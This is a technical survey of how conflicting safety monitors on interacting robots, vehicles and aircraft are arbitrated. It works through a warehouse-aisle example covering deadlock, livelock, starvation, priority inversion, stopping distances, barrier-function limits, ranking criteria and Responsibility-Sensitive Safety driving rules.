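# Priority schemes for resolving conflicts between safety monitors on interacting AI agents

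## Safety monitors, priority and the ways arbitration fails

A safety monitor is a component of a robot, vehicle or software agent that checks what the agent is about to do and can block or replace the action. Researchers also call it an enforcer, shield, safety filter or guardrail. Engineers add one when they cannot verify the rest of the agent, which may be a learned model or a very large program, and want its actions to pass through a small component that they trust.

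When agents with safety monitors interact, two monitors may conflict by requiring or allowing actions that cannot all happen. Arbitration is the procedure that decides which monitor prevails. It often works by priority, where each monitor has a rank, either fixed or changing over time, and the higher-ranked monitor takes precedence.

Most of the theory comes from operating systems. A scheduler, the part of the system that decides which program runs next, has to divide a processor and other resources among competing programs, and the vocabulary for what can go wrong developed around that problem. Aviation has decades of operational experience. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that issues resolution advisories, which are instructions to the pilots to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, and two aircraft on converging paths must not both climb. Robotics has contributed monitors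 for self-driving machines, and robotaxis have recently provided examples of standoffs on public streets. Very little of this work is about ranking safety monitors as such, so a designer has to borrow results from it and check whether each one still holds.

### One step of a monitor

A robot's safety monitor runs once per control cycle. It reads the state of the robot and its surroundings and predicts where the ordinary controller's proposed action would lead. Then it either allows the action or overrides it.

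Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe a simple safety filter called model predictive shielding. Suppose the robot's emergency manoeuvre is to brake. The monitor simulates one cycle of the proposed action followed by braking. If the simulated robot stops without hitting anything, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise it brakes immediately, which is safe because the previous cycle's check showed that the robot could brake safely from its current state. A robot that can brake safely at the start can therefore always do so, provided the simulation's model is accurate.

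Braking is the fallback action in this example, meaning an action that an agent can always take safely while it yields. Other machines need different fallbacks. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on fighter jets, for example, uses a preset roll and pull-up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) includes the fallback in its three-part definition: a fallback policy, a check on each proposed action, and an intervention scheme that overrides actions that fail the check. The paper uses the word "monitor" only for the check. The intervention scheme can switch fully to the fallback, which tends to make the motion jerky when the controller keeps steering towards danger, or it can choose the action nearest to the proposed one that passes the check.

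A safety monitor has to act before harm becomes unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is already in an unsafe state, because it is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A monitor's assessment of safety is therefore always a prediction, and when other agents are present, it is partly a prediction of what they will do.

### Three robots and one aisle

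Suppose a warehouse has an aisle 20 metres long and one robot wide, with racks on both sides and a broad corridor at each end. Robots A, B and C carry goods through the aisle in both directions. They drive at up to 2 metres per second and brake at 1 metre per second squared, so from full speed a robot needs 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop.

Each robot has its own monitor, which measures the robot's position and speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle in front and behind. The monitor also receives by radio the position, planned path and rank of any robot within 30 metres. It can let the controller's command through, slow the robot down, stop it and hold it, or back it out at a crawl if the floor behind is clear. It controls only its own robot, so A's monitor cannot brake B.

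*Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019) studies almost this arrangement on a grid. Each agent has an enforcer that can change only that agent's path, and nearby agents exchange the next few steps of their plans (the number of steps is the lookahead). In the smallest example, a blue agent plans three moves to the left and a green agent plans three moves down, and both would reach the same cell at the second step. Blue has the lower priority, so its enforcer replaces the three moves with a five-move detour, while green carries on as planned.

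Single-file passages like the aisle are common, and several papers study them. *Contribution to the Formal Specification and Verification of a Multi-Agent Robotic System* (Akhtar and Missen, 2016) models carrier robots on a single-lane road between two storehouses, divided into nine sections. Loaded carriers have priority, and an empty carrier that meets one on the central stretch backs up and waits in a parking section until the loaded one has passed. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveys doorways, hallways, crossings and blind corners, where typically two to four agents compete for space that holds one. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, notes that robots that block one another lower a warehouse's throughput and reliability.

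### Why correct monitors clash

Let A reach the west end of the aisle just as B reaches the east end. What should A's monitor predict about B?

A's monitor could let A enter the aisle on the assumption that B will hold back. But B's monitor runs the same software and makes the same assumption about A, so both robots enter and have to brake in the middle. If A's monitor instead guards against the worst B might do, it keeps A out. B's monitor then keeps B out too, and the aisle stays empty. Neither monitor has a bug in either case, since each keeps its own robot from hitting anything, which is all it was designed to do.

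*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) formalizes the cautious option. Each agent's filter takes the minimum of the safety condition over everything the other agents might do, and permits only actions that pass even then. If a single agent can find a permitted action, the safety condition holds for the whole group, whatever the others choose. But there may be no permitted action, even in situations where a central controller choosing all the agents' actions together would have found a set that works. In tight, symmetric spaces this happens often and the robots get stuck, according to *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023).

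Chandra and colleagues attribute the problem to symmetry. Two robots, A and B, meet at a narrow doorway with the same information and incentives, and either could go first with equally good results. Unless something breaks the tie, they may freeze or oscillate. A rank breaks the tie, even if it is not wise or fair, as long as A's rank differs from B's and both monitors know which is higher.

A less obvious source of conflict is the override itself. Hsu and colleagues point out that a monitor's guarantee holds only under stated operating conditions, which include the behaviour of nearby agents. Suppose A's monitor clears a path based on the plan B has just broadcast, and B's monitor then overrides that plan. A's guarantee no longer applies, because it assumed B would follow the plan. Arbitration therefore has to resolve the conflicts that overrides create as well as the original ones.

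### Safety and progress

Leslie Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) distinguishes safety from liveness, and this distinction classifies most of these failures. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness, or progress, property requires that something wanted eventually happens.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives formal definitions of safety and liveness. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property *P* as the set of executions that satisfy it. *P* is a safety property if every execution outside *P* violates it at some definite point, after which no continuation can repair the violation. *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning of an execution has at least one continuation that satisfies *P*. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety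 property and a liveness property. For example, "every robot gets through without a collision" combines the safety property that no robots collide with the liveness property that every robot eventually gets through. The two parts call for different kinds of proof.

In the aisle example, the safety property is that no two robots ever touch, and the progress property is that every robot that requests passage eventually gets through. If A, B and C all brake to a stop in the corridors and stay there, the safety property holds permanently, but the progress property fails because none of them gets through.

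This is a real design hazard, because standing still is the easiest way to pass a safety check. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot in a static environment can avoid collisions forever by not moving, but its buyers may well return it. They also recall early self-driving prototypes that could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Some monitors are designed to stop a robot permanently. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes one that tests conditions before and after every action. After any violation, it halts the robot and rejects all further actions, so the planner cannot override the halt. That is sensible for one robot on a bench, but it would leave A blocking the aisle.

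Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property and freedom from starvation as a liveness property. Although a deadlock in the aisle harms only the schedule, it counts as a "bad thing" in their sense because it begins at a definite moment and never ends without outside help. Starvation has no such moment, since B might get through in the next minute however long it has waited. Testers can therefore prove from a log that a deadlock occurred, but no finite log is enough to prove that a robot is starving for ever. They can get round this by adding a deadline. "B passes within ten minutes" is a safety property, so they can refute it with a stopwatch.

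### Four ways to lose progress

A enters the aisle from the west, B enters from the east, and they stop nose to nose, each waiting for the other to clear the way. This is a deadlock, a state in which each agent in a group waits for another in the group, so none can move. Computer scientists have a short list of conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) uses a more physical test, in which robots at a crossing are deadlocked if all their speeds and commanded accelerations are zero and none of them has cleared the crossing.

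An engineer might patch this with a rule that a robot blocked for ten seconds backs out and tries again. A and B then back out at the same time, find the aisle empty, drive in, and meet in the middle again. In a livelock like this, the agents keep changing their actions in response to one another, but none gets closer to its goal.

Starvation is harder to notice from the outside, because the other agents keep making progress. In Akhtar and Missen's scheme, loaded robots have priority over empty ones. If A and C keep carrying loads in both directions, B waits for ever, empty, at the east end, while the warehouse's throughput figures may look excellent. Raju and colleagues let priorities change over time for this reason, since under a static ranking some agent might have to alter its path endlessly. They call the danger "live-lock", but the field uses such terms loosely, so a reader has to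 check which failure an author has ruled out.

Priority inversion requires all three robots. The lowest-ranked robot, C, is inside the aisle, and the highest-ranked, A, has an urgent order and is waiting for C to come out. At the exit, C has to yield to the middle-ranked robot, B, which is driving back and forth across the opening. B is therefore holding up A, which outranks it. All three may eventually get through, but the most urgent robot has to wait for less urgent ones. The longest time they can delay A is its blocking time. One way to shorten it is priority inheritance, which would lend A's rank to C until C left the aisle.

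### Stopping takes room

A scheduler can stop a low-priority program immediately and at any point, because the program loses only time. Its memory stays intact, so it can resume where it left off, even an hour later.

Much of this carries over to software agents that act by calling tools. *What Can Be Enforced? (2026)* shows that, for any safety property that some history can satisfy, blocking an action never turns an acceptable history into an unacceptable one, so doing nothing is a safe default for these agents.

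A moving vehicle cannot stop instantly, so arbitration must finish while the vehicle that has to yield still has room to stop. The faster that vehicle is moving, the earlier the decision must reach it. Suppose robot A is driving at full speed and needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from the aisle when it learns that robot B has the higher rank, it will enter the aisle whatever its monitor decides, even though the ranking was correct.

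Rostomyan and colleagues include braking distance in their safety rule for crossings. For each robot they compute a radius *R* = *v*²/(2|*u*|) + *d*, where *v* is its speed, *u* the deceleration that the designer assumes, and *d* a fixed margin. At most one robot may be inside the smallest of these circles around the centre of the crossing. In their simulations the robots have a target speed of 3 metres per second and can brake at 3.4 metres per second squared, but the rule assumes only 30 per cent of that braking. This gives a stopping distance of 4.4 metres at the target speed, compared with 1.3 metres at full braking. Even so, the safety constraint sometimes has to be relaxed slightly because the robots' braking is limited. Tuning the penalty cannot prevent this, so they compensate with a wider margin.

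*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup controller, starting there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. The set of recoverable states has to allow for inertia. A monitor that must yield has to receive the order to yield while its robot is still in a recoverable state.

Stopping can also cause harm even when there is room for it. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes that, in the home, hard braking can spill a hot drink and a robot that freezes in mid-motion may lose its balance. On the road, the accepted goal is a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the shoulder, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats reaching it as a manoeuvre in its own right.

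Results from grid models and schedulers often include the assumption that an agent can stand still at any time. Raju and colleagues state this explicitly. Every cell in their grid links back to itself, so an agent may stay put at any step. For the warehouse robots, the assumption is roughly true if a cell is at least as long as the stopping distance, which is 2 metres at full speed. With shorter cells, the robots would have to drive more slowly for the proof to apply.

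## Finding the conflicts and ranking the monitors

A designer can look for conflicts by writing down the set of actions each monitor allows and checking whether any action appears in every set. If one does, the agent can take it and satisfy every monitor. Otherwise, the monitors conflict and need arbitration.

### Two speed limits and no legal speed

Suppose robot A has broken down in the aisle, B is driving towards it, and C is following B at 2 metres per second. The monitors have to keep the robots at least half a metre apart. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) limits the speed at which two robots may approach each other to √(2*a*(*d* − *D*)), where *d* is the distance between them, *D* the required clearance and *a* the deceleration available. If they brake steadily from that speed, they stop approaching each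 other exactly when they are *D* apart.

B is 1 metre from A, which leaves half a metre to spare. With braking of 1 metre per second squared, the formula gives √(2 × 1 × 0.5) = 1, so B may drive at up to 1 metre per second. C is 0.625 metres behind B, which leaves 0.125 metres to spare. Counting only C's brakes, C may close on B at √(2 × 1 × 0.125) = 0.5 metres per second. Since C is driving at 2, B has to drive at 1.5 or more. Each limit makes sense by itself, but B cannot meet both.

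Wu and colleagues also define a conflict as a set of limits that a robot can meet one at a time but not together. They separately count cases where a robot cannot meet even one limit, which can happen if the designer has overestimated its brakes. Ranking the limits does not help in these cases, because there is no second limit to set aside. Their simulated warehouse contained drones, ground robots and people who ignored the robots. Even when every robot had the right limits and braking figures, 20 to 70 per cent of episodes included a safety violation, depending on the scenario, and every violation followed a conflict. Most violations were shallow, with a median deepest intrusion of 10 to 17 per cent of the required distance.

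*Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no check with a number, the feasibility reserve. In effect, an action's margin is the smallest amount by which it meets any of the limits, with a violation counted as negative. The reserve is the largest margin that any possible action achieves, so a common action exists exactly when the reserve is zero or more. B's best speed is 1.25, which breaks both limits by 0.25, so the reserve is −0.25 metres per second.

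The calculation also identifies the limits responsible for a conflict. The number of limits needed to explain any conflict is at most one more than the number of independent controls, so two are enough for a robot that controls only its speed. In 94 per cent of 52 conflicts, relaxing an interaction that the calculation had identified restored a common action.

A positive reserve describes only the present moment, as Sah and Keshavan note. Suppose C is instead 1.625 metres behind B, with 1.125 metres to spare. C may then close at 1.5 metres per second, so B may drive at any speed from 0.5 to 1, and the reserve is +0.25. But C needs 2 metres to stop, and the spare room in front of B and behind it totals only 1.625 metres. As long as A stays where it is, B and C cannot avoid breaking one of the clearances.

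### When separate rules leave a way out

*Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that rules out such traps. In the paper's setting, a robot moves between a finite number of places, and a separate software agent is in charge of each requirement. At every step, a scheduler picks one agent at random to choose the next move.

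Safety fails in this setting if the agents do not communicate. Suppose one agent must keep the robot out of a place that another agent's policy sometimes enters. If the second agent always has at least some fixed chance of getting the next turn, the robot will almost surely end up in the forbidden place. Avni and colleagues therefore have every agent send its set of safe moves to the agent chosen for that turn. A move is safe for an agent if the agent could still meet its own requirement afterwards. The chosen agent then picks a move that is in every set.

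This works as long as the sets have a move in common. They always do if the requirements are "mutually safety-closed", which means that whenever the robot can still meet each of two requirements separately, it can still meet both together. Formally, if Pref(*φ*) is the set of finite paths that can be extended to satisfy requirement *φ*, then every path in both Pref(*φ*₁) and Pref(*φ*₂) is also in Pref(*φ*₁ ∩ *φ*₂).

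The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot is in a place that every agent considers safe, but every place it can move to next is forbidden by at least one agent. Then the robot could still meet each requirement separately but not all of them together, which the condition rules out.

The condition fails, for example, for a delivery robot with two monitors. One must stop it from running out of charge, and the other must keep it out of a corridor that people use. The robot reaches a junction with so little charge left that the only charger within reach is through the corridor. The first monitor now allows only the corridor, which the second forbids. Both monitors had allowed the move to the junction because each rule, taken alone, could still be kept from there.

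To repair this, the designer can forbid the robot from arriving at the junction with so little charge, then forbid any situation from which every move leads to a forbidden one, and repeat until there are no more situations to forbid. But this calculation requires all the rules in one place, so the designer gives up some of the independence that made separate monitors attractive. B was in the same kind of trap when its reserve was +0.25, because it could still have kept its distance from A or from C, but not from both.

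### Why safe pairs do not make a safe group

Many monitors handle agents one pair at a time. Choi, Aloor and colleagues show how this fails with a third agent in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2025). For each pair, they compute how close the two agents would come if both did their best to stay apart. The pair's safety margin is that distance minus the required separation, and the two agents can avoid each other if the margin is zero or more.

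In one example, three air taxis start with adequate margins for all three pairs. They still come too close, even though each tries to avoid the others, because avoiding one aircraft can conflict with avoiding another. Control theorists use the term "leaky corner" for such a state, which is safe for every pair but unsafe for the group. Computing the safe states of the whole group would avoid the problem, but the amount of computation grows too quickly with the number of agents for this to be practical.

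Choi and colleagues instead use a distance, the potential conflict range. Beyond this range, an agent can stay clear of another whatever the other does. If an agent has at most one neighbour inside the range, the two can cooperate while all other agents keep away. The range is 1 metre for small drones with a required separation of half a metre, and 4,600 feet for air taxis with a required separation of 2,200 feet.

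The system has three layers. The first is a policy that steers each agent. It is trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and its reward is reduced when more than one neighbour is inside the range and closing in. If several neighbours get close anyway, a prioritization step selects the one with the smallest margin. A safety filter then makes the smallest change to the agent's action that satisfies the constraint with that neighbour.

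This is a ranking by urgency. A pair's margin is the same for both agents, so, barring ties, the two agents in the most danger select each other. A third agent may select one of them and rely on its cooperation, which may not come because the selected agent is busy with the other member of its pair. Choi and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to pairs.

In simulations with eight drones, their method had no near-collisions, while two earlier methods had them in about 9 per cent of recorded time steps. With four drones, all three methods did well. In a test with real hardware, three drones using their method flew through two shared waypoints in 12.95 seconds. With a policy trained without the safety filter, the drones took 25.29 seconds, and one missed a waypoint and had to come round again. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the flights did not test the drones' own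 sensors.

The air taxi simulations are a harder test because the aircraft cannot stop or hover. When eight aircraft merged into one corridor towards San Francisco, the mean travel time with the full method was 451 seconds, against 618 for a policy trained with the filter but without the penalty for crowding. Near-collisions fell from 0.042 to 0.021 per cent of time steps. However, several aircraft were inside the conflict range 3.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for a policy trained with no safety measures. With 16 aircraft on two crossing corridors, the near-collision rates of the full method and the policy trained with no safety measures were almost equal, at 0.056 and 0.058 per cent. None of these comparisons changes only the prioritization rule, so they are evidence for the layered system but not for ranking by the smallest margin.

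### Settling the conflicts that remain

Before ranking the monitors, a designer can remove some conflicts by dividing the work of avoidance better between the robots. Wu and colleagues give each robot in a pair a share in proportion to its braking, and give a robot near a person all the work. Sah and Keshavan recalculate the shares as the robots move, to leave as much room as possible for whichever robot has the least. In paired simulations, this cut the share of control steps with a conflict from roughly 50 per cent to 6.2 per cent, and the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160.

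The simplest way to resolve the remaining conflicts is to obey the strictest monitor. If one neighbour limits B to 1 metre per second and another limits it to 0.6, B drives at 0.6. The monitors have to share their limits, but they don't need to be ranked.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a modified F-16. The system computes a margin for each limit on the aircraft's position, such as its height above a minimum altitude or its distance from a forbidden area, and acts on the smallest. As that margin shrinks, the system blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. One manoeuvre is enough because it takes the aircraft away from the forbidden area without changing its altitude. In September 2024 the system completed all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.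 The only violations the paper reports are slight overshoots of the g-force limit, which the system enforced separately by capping the commands.

Obeying the strictest monitor fails when no single action is the most cautious. For example, if one monitor requires agent B to brake because of agent A, and another requires it to speed up because of agent C, neither limit is stricter.

A ranking can settle this conflict because B drops the lower-ranked limit. B and C must both identify that limit early. Suppose B is driving at 1 metre per second and the limit from A ranks higher. B brakes for A. C brakes equally hard but is still 1 metre per second faster, so it runs into the back of B. If the limit from C ranks higher, B drives into A. At this point the ranking only determines which robot B collides with. C could have dropped back in time if its monitor had applied the ranking when A broke down.

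Another approach relaxes the least important limit. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) adds a slack variable to each constraint, which measures how far the agent violates it, and gives each slack variable a weight. The filter selects the action with the lowest total penalty, so violations fall mainly on constraints with low weights, and the weights can change with the situation. Suppose the penalty grows with the square of the violation. With equal weights, B would drive at 1.25 metres per second. If the limit from A had nine times the weight, B would drive at 1.05 metres per second.

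Relaxing limits by weight works between agents only if they use the same weights and measure violations the same way. The main danger is a compromise that breaks both limits when the agent could have kept one. If one monitor commands a swerve to the left and another a swerve to the right, averaging the two sends the agent straight into the obstacle. Sah and Keshavan's method finds the interactions that cause a conflict, but one of those may be protecting a person, so choosing which limit to relax also takes some care.

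Priorities can also be a matter of degree. Rostomyan and colleagues use a matrix of yielding preferences to set how strongly each robot gives way to each of the others. They derive conditions on the matrix that rule out deadlock.

### Ranking hazards on one machine

Ranking by the severity of the hazard is easiest when all the monitors are on one machine, where a single computer can compare them. The F-16 has an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground, and the US Air Force has also developed one for avoiding collisions between aircraft. An Air Force programme official told Warrior Maven that aircraft with the second system exchange data 20 times a second and agree on escape manoeuvres, and that engineers were studying situations in which both systems would activate at once. For example, pulling up to avoid a hillside might take the aircraft into the path of another.

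Accident statistics do not settle which hazard should come first. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying into terrain accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) attributes about 25 per cent of F-16 operational mishaps to mid-air collisions in a fact sheet. The two hazards look similar by number of accidents, but terrain is clearly the greater danger by number of deaths. These figures are also averages, and arbitration has to compare the two outcomes that threaten a particular aircraft at a particular moment.

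NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture ranks outcomes explicitly. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* describes separate monitors for hazards such as terrain, other aircraft and the edge of the permitted airspace. A monitor that detects a problem requests a manoeuvre and reports the consequence at stake. A component called the Moral Compass then selects the request with the highest consequence.

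Hook and Skoog explain in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that the rules of behaviour determine when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the vehicle. They prefer several simple monitors to a single "mother of all" monitor because the simple ones are more robust and easier to verify. With several monitors, the aircraft needs a switch with several positions and a ranking to control it. NASA began flight tests on a small uncrewed aircraft in May 2017. In one demonstration with conflicting monitors, the software passed control between the route follower, the no-fly-zone monitor and the ground-collision monitor.

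For a later uncrewed aircraft, Skoog classes a collision in the air as loss of life and a collision with the ground as loss of property. That is reasonable when nobody is on board, since the other aircraft may be carrying people. In an F-16, hitting the ground is likely to kill the pilot. The air-collision and ground-collision monitors may therefore need a different order on different aircraft, and a warehouse robot's rank may have to change when it picks up a hazardous load.

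Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, recommend that multiple monitors and their fallbacks be consistent with one another. They also cite an industry requirement that exactly one function supply the output at any time. One switch can enforce this on a single aircraft, but two robots share no switch, so each has to work out for itself which of them yields.

### What separate agents can rank by

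| Criterion | What both agents need to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of hazard | What harm each might cause or suffer by yielding, on a shared scale | Equal hazards tie, and owners have a reason to exaggerate |
| Safety margin | Positions and speeds of both agents | The order can flip as they move, and in a group the choice may not be mutual |
| Position | Where each agent is, from the same measurements | Small errors reverse a close call, and some rules produce cycles |
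| Identity number | Each other's number | The number has nothing to do with danger, and the same agent always yields |
| Waiting time | When each began to wait, on a common clock | Clock errors change the order, and a long wait does not make an agent's case urgent |

Position is a natural criterion for the aisle, because a robot already inside has to come out before another can use it, whatever their ranks. When two robots reach opposite ends at about the same time, position is less useful, and the designer needs another criterion to decide which goes first.

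An identity number never changes, so agents need to exchange it only once, and if every number is unique, it always determines which of two agents has priority. Airliners use their aircraft addresses this way when their collision avoidance systems choose incompatible advisories. Ranking agents by waiting time spreads delays more fairly, but the agents have to keep exchanging up-to-date information.

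Severity is the strongest candidate for the first ranking criterion when yielding could hurt someone. Ranking by severity works well within one fleet, where one operator sets the scale. Between companies, an operator can get its robots through faster by reporting its deliveries as critical, so the scale needs rules about who may claim each level and a way to check those claims.

### No cycles, no ties and the same answer everywhere

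A ranking must not contain cycles. A cycle can arise if a designer ranks each pair of robots by whichever criterion seems most relevant to that pair. For example, A might outrank B because A's load is more hazardous, B might outrank C because B is closer to the aisle, and C might outrank A because C has waited longer. Each robot must then yield to another, so all three wait. The road rule of giving way to the right has the same flaw when four cars reach a crossing together.

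To avoid cycles in the ranking, the designer can apply the same criteria in the same order to every pair of robots. For example, the robots might compare hazard class first, then waiting time, then identity number. As in alphabetical order, each later criterion matters only if the earlier ones are tied, so the ranking cannot contain a cycle. It also breaks every tie, as long as the last criterion is unique to each robot.

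The robots must also agree on which of them has priority. Suppose the robot closer to the aisle goes first. A's sensors measure A as 3.0 metres from its entrance and B as 3.1 metres from the opposite one, while B's sensors measure 3.0 metres for B and 3.1 for A. Each robot calculates that it has priority, so both drive in. If the errors go the other way, each calculates that the other has priority, so both wait.

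To fix this, each robot should broadcast its own distance, and both should compare the two broadcast numbers. Errors of a few centimetres do not matter if both robots use the same numbers. The robots must also use numbers from the same round of messages and keep to the result until the winner has left the aisle, since otherwise the order could change while a robot is inside. A robot that does not receive the other's number should treat itself as lower-ranked. Lost messages can then, at worst, leave both robots waiting outside.

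## Giving the agent that yields a safe fallback

A ranking decides which agent yields, but that agent can yield only if it has a safe way to do so. For example, a robot that receives no message from its rival can treat itself as lower-ranked, but it can wait outside the aisle only if it still has room to stop there. The designer therefore has to make sure that every agent always has a fallback action that is safe from its current position and at its current speed. This applies to high-ranked agents too, since each may meet one that ranks higher.

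A condition like this is an invariant if it is true at the start and no permitted step can make it false. To prove it, an engineer checks that the starting state meets the condition and that every permitted step from a state that meets it leads to another state that does. A monitor that maintains the fallback invariant has to reject actions that cause a collision, as well as any action after which its own robot, or one nearby, could no longer fall back safely.

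### How much room the aisle needs

Suppose A and B are driving towards each other in the aisle at 2 metres per second, and both can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Half a second passes between the start of arbitration and the brakes taking hold. This delay covers the radio messages, the comparison of ranks and the lag in the brakes.

Each robot travels 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre during the delay and 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres while braking. Each therefore needs 3 metres to stop, so the two robots need a gap of 6 metres when arbitration starts, or 6.5 metres if they must stop half a metre apart. Every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 0.4 metres to the gap.

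Both robots have to brake, including the higher-ranked one, because A would drive into B if only B stopped. Once they are face to face in the aisle, the ranking can only determine which of them backs out.

It is better to decide which robot gets the aisle before either one enters. A robot that has not yet won the aisle must be able to stop before the entrance, so at speed *v* it must be at least 0.5*v* + *v*²/2 metres away. That is 3 metres at full speed and 1 metre at 1 metre per second. A robot still waiting for an answer at the 3-metre point slows down so that it always has this stopping distance, and one that has already won drives straight in. The designer should also move the stopping point back from the entrance, because a robot waiting there would block the winner's way out.

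The radio range also sets a limit. If A and B approach opposite ends of the 20-metre aisle in step, they come within the 30-metre radio range when each is 5 metres from its entrance. They can then wait up to one second before starting arbitration. If the aisle were longer than 24 metres, both could pass the 3-metre point before either had heard from the other. They would still have plenty of room to stop inside, but one would have to back out.

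### Dividing the duty to brake

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, base a set of driving rules on stopping distances like these in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They note that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and makes up for reasonable mistakes by others.

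For one car following another, they define the safe distance as

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂),

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's response time, and *a* is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at *b*₁ or harder, and it assumes that the front car never brakes harder than *b*₂.

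Suppose C follows B at 2 metres per second, with the same brakes and the same half-second delay, and does not accelerate. The safe distance is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 metre. If C must allow for B braking twice as hard, it rises to 2 metres. If C assumes no limit on B's braking, it rises to 3 metres, as though B were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that assuming very hard braking covers more real cases but makes driving extremely defensive, and they want regulators to set the values.

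When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake once its response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than *b*₂. This division removes the conflict between B's two speed limits, because C alone is responsible for the gap behind B. Each neighbour in the lane imposes at most an upper limit on B's acceleration, so B can satisfy all the limits by obeying the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this depends on the exact definitions. If front cars also had to speed up for fast cars behind them, the contradictions would return.

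RSS also includes a form of priority. Where two routes cross and one has right of way, the distance is safe if the car on the other route can still stop before the crossing, and the priority car may then drive normally. In effect, this is the fallback invariant applied to a junction. But a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to do so. The rule is "right of way is given, not taken", so in the aisle, A may not drive at B just because A ranks higher.

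The safety proof uses induction over time. Two cars can collide only after the gap between them has become unsafe, and if both respond properly from that moment, they do not collide. A road where every car follows the rules therefore has no collisions. When only some cars follow the rules, the guarantee is about responsibility. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that a car following a rule is guaranteed to behave responsibly, while the proof of safety assumes that the other cars do too.

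None of this guarantees progress. If A and B meet head-on, RSS requires both to brake to a full stop. After that, each may stay where it is or reverse, but neither may drive forward. No rule obliges either of them to reverse, so they can stay stopped forever while complying with RSS.

Later work adds goals to RSS. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes rules with a proof that the car stays safe and reaches a goal, such as stopping at a chosen point on the hard shoulder. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) divides that manoeuvre into adjusting speed to merge between two cars, changing lanes and stopping. This work shows that one car can complete one manoeuvre under stated conditions, but not that every car in a group will get through.

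### Rules of the Road

In *Rules of the Road*, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) prove both safety and progress for cars that all follow the same protocol on a simplified road network. The protocol adapts the drinking philosophers algorithm, a method for sharing resources between neighbouring programs, to vehicles that need time to stop.

The cars are all of one type and move in discrete steps on a grid of streets. Each direction of a street has at most two lanes, and traffic lights control every intersection. A car's fallback is to brake as hard as possible in a straight line until it stops, which may take several steps. Each car knows the state and intentions of every car within a surrounding region that Cai and colleagues call its bubble. They calculate the bubble from the cars' dynamics so that it includes every car whose next move or braking path could interfere with its own.

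At each step, the car furthest ahead on each side of a street goes first, followed by the cars behind it in order, and cars that are level go at the same time. Position along a street is a whole number, so this order cannot contain a cycle. Cars on different streets have no order between them and rely on the traffic lights.

Before its turn, a car chooses an intended action using ten rules arranged in tiers, with safety and traffic law above progress. At this stage it ignores possible collisions with moving cars, because otherwise it would never propose a lane change that needed another car's cooperation. A later check covers those collisions and prevents the car from making an unsafe move it has proposed.

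Two intended actions conflict if they would put both cars on the same grid point or leave the car behind without a safe fallback. A car that wants to change lanes sends a conflict request to each car in its bubble that it conflicts with, if that car has the same heading and is level with or behind it. It may not send a request if the other car would still be too close after braking as hard as possible. This restriction matters most for the fallback, because it prevents a car from being asked to yield when yielding would not be enough.

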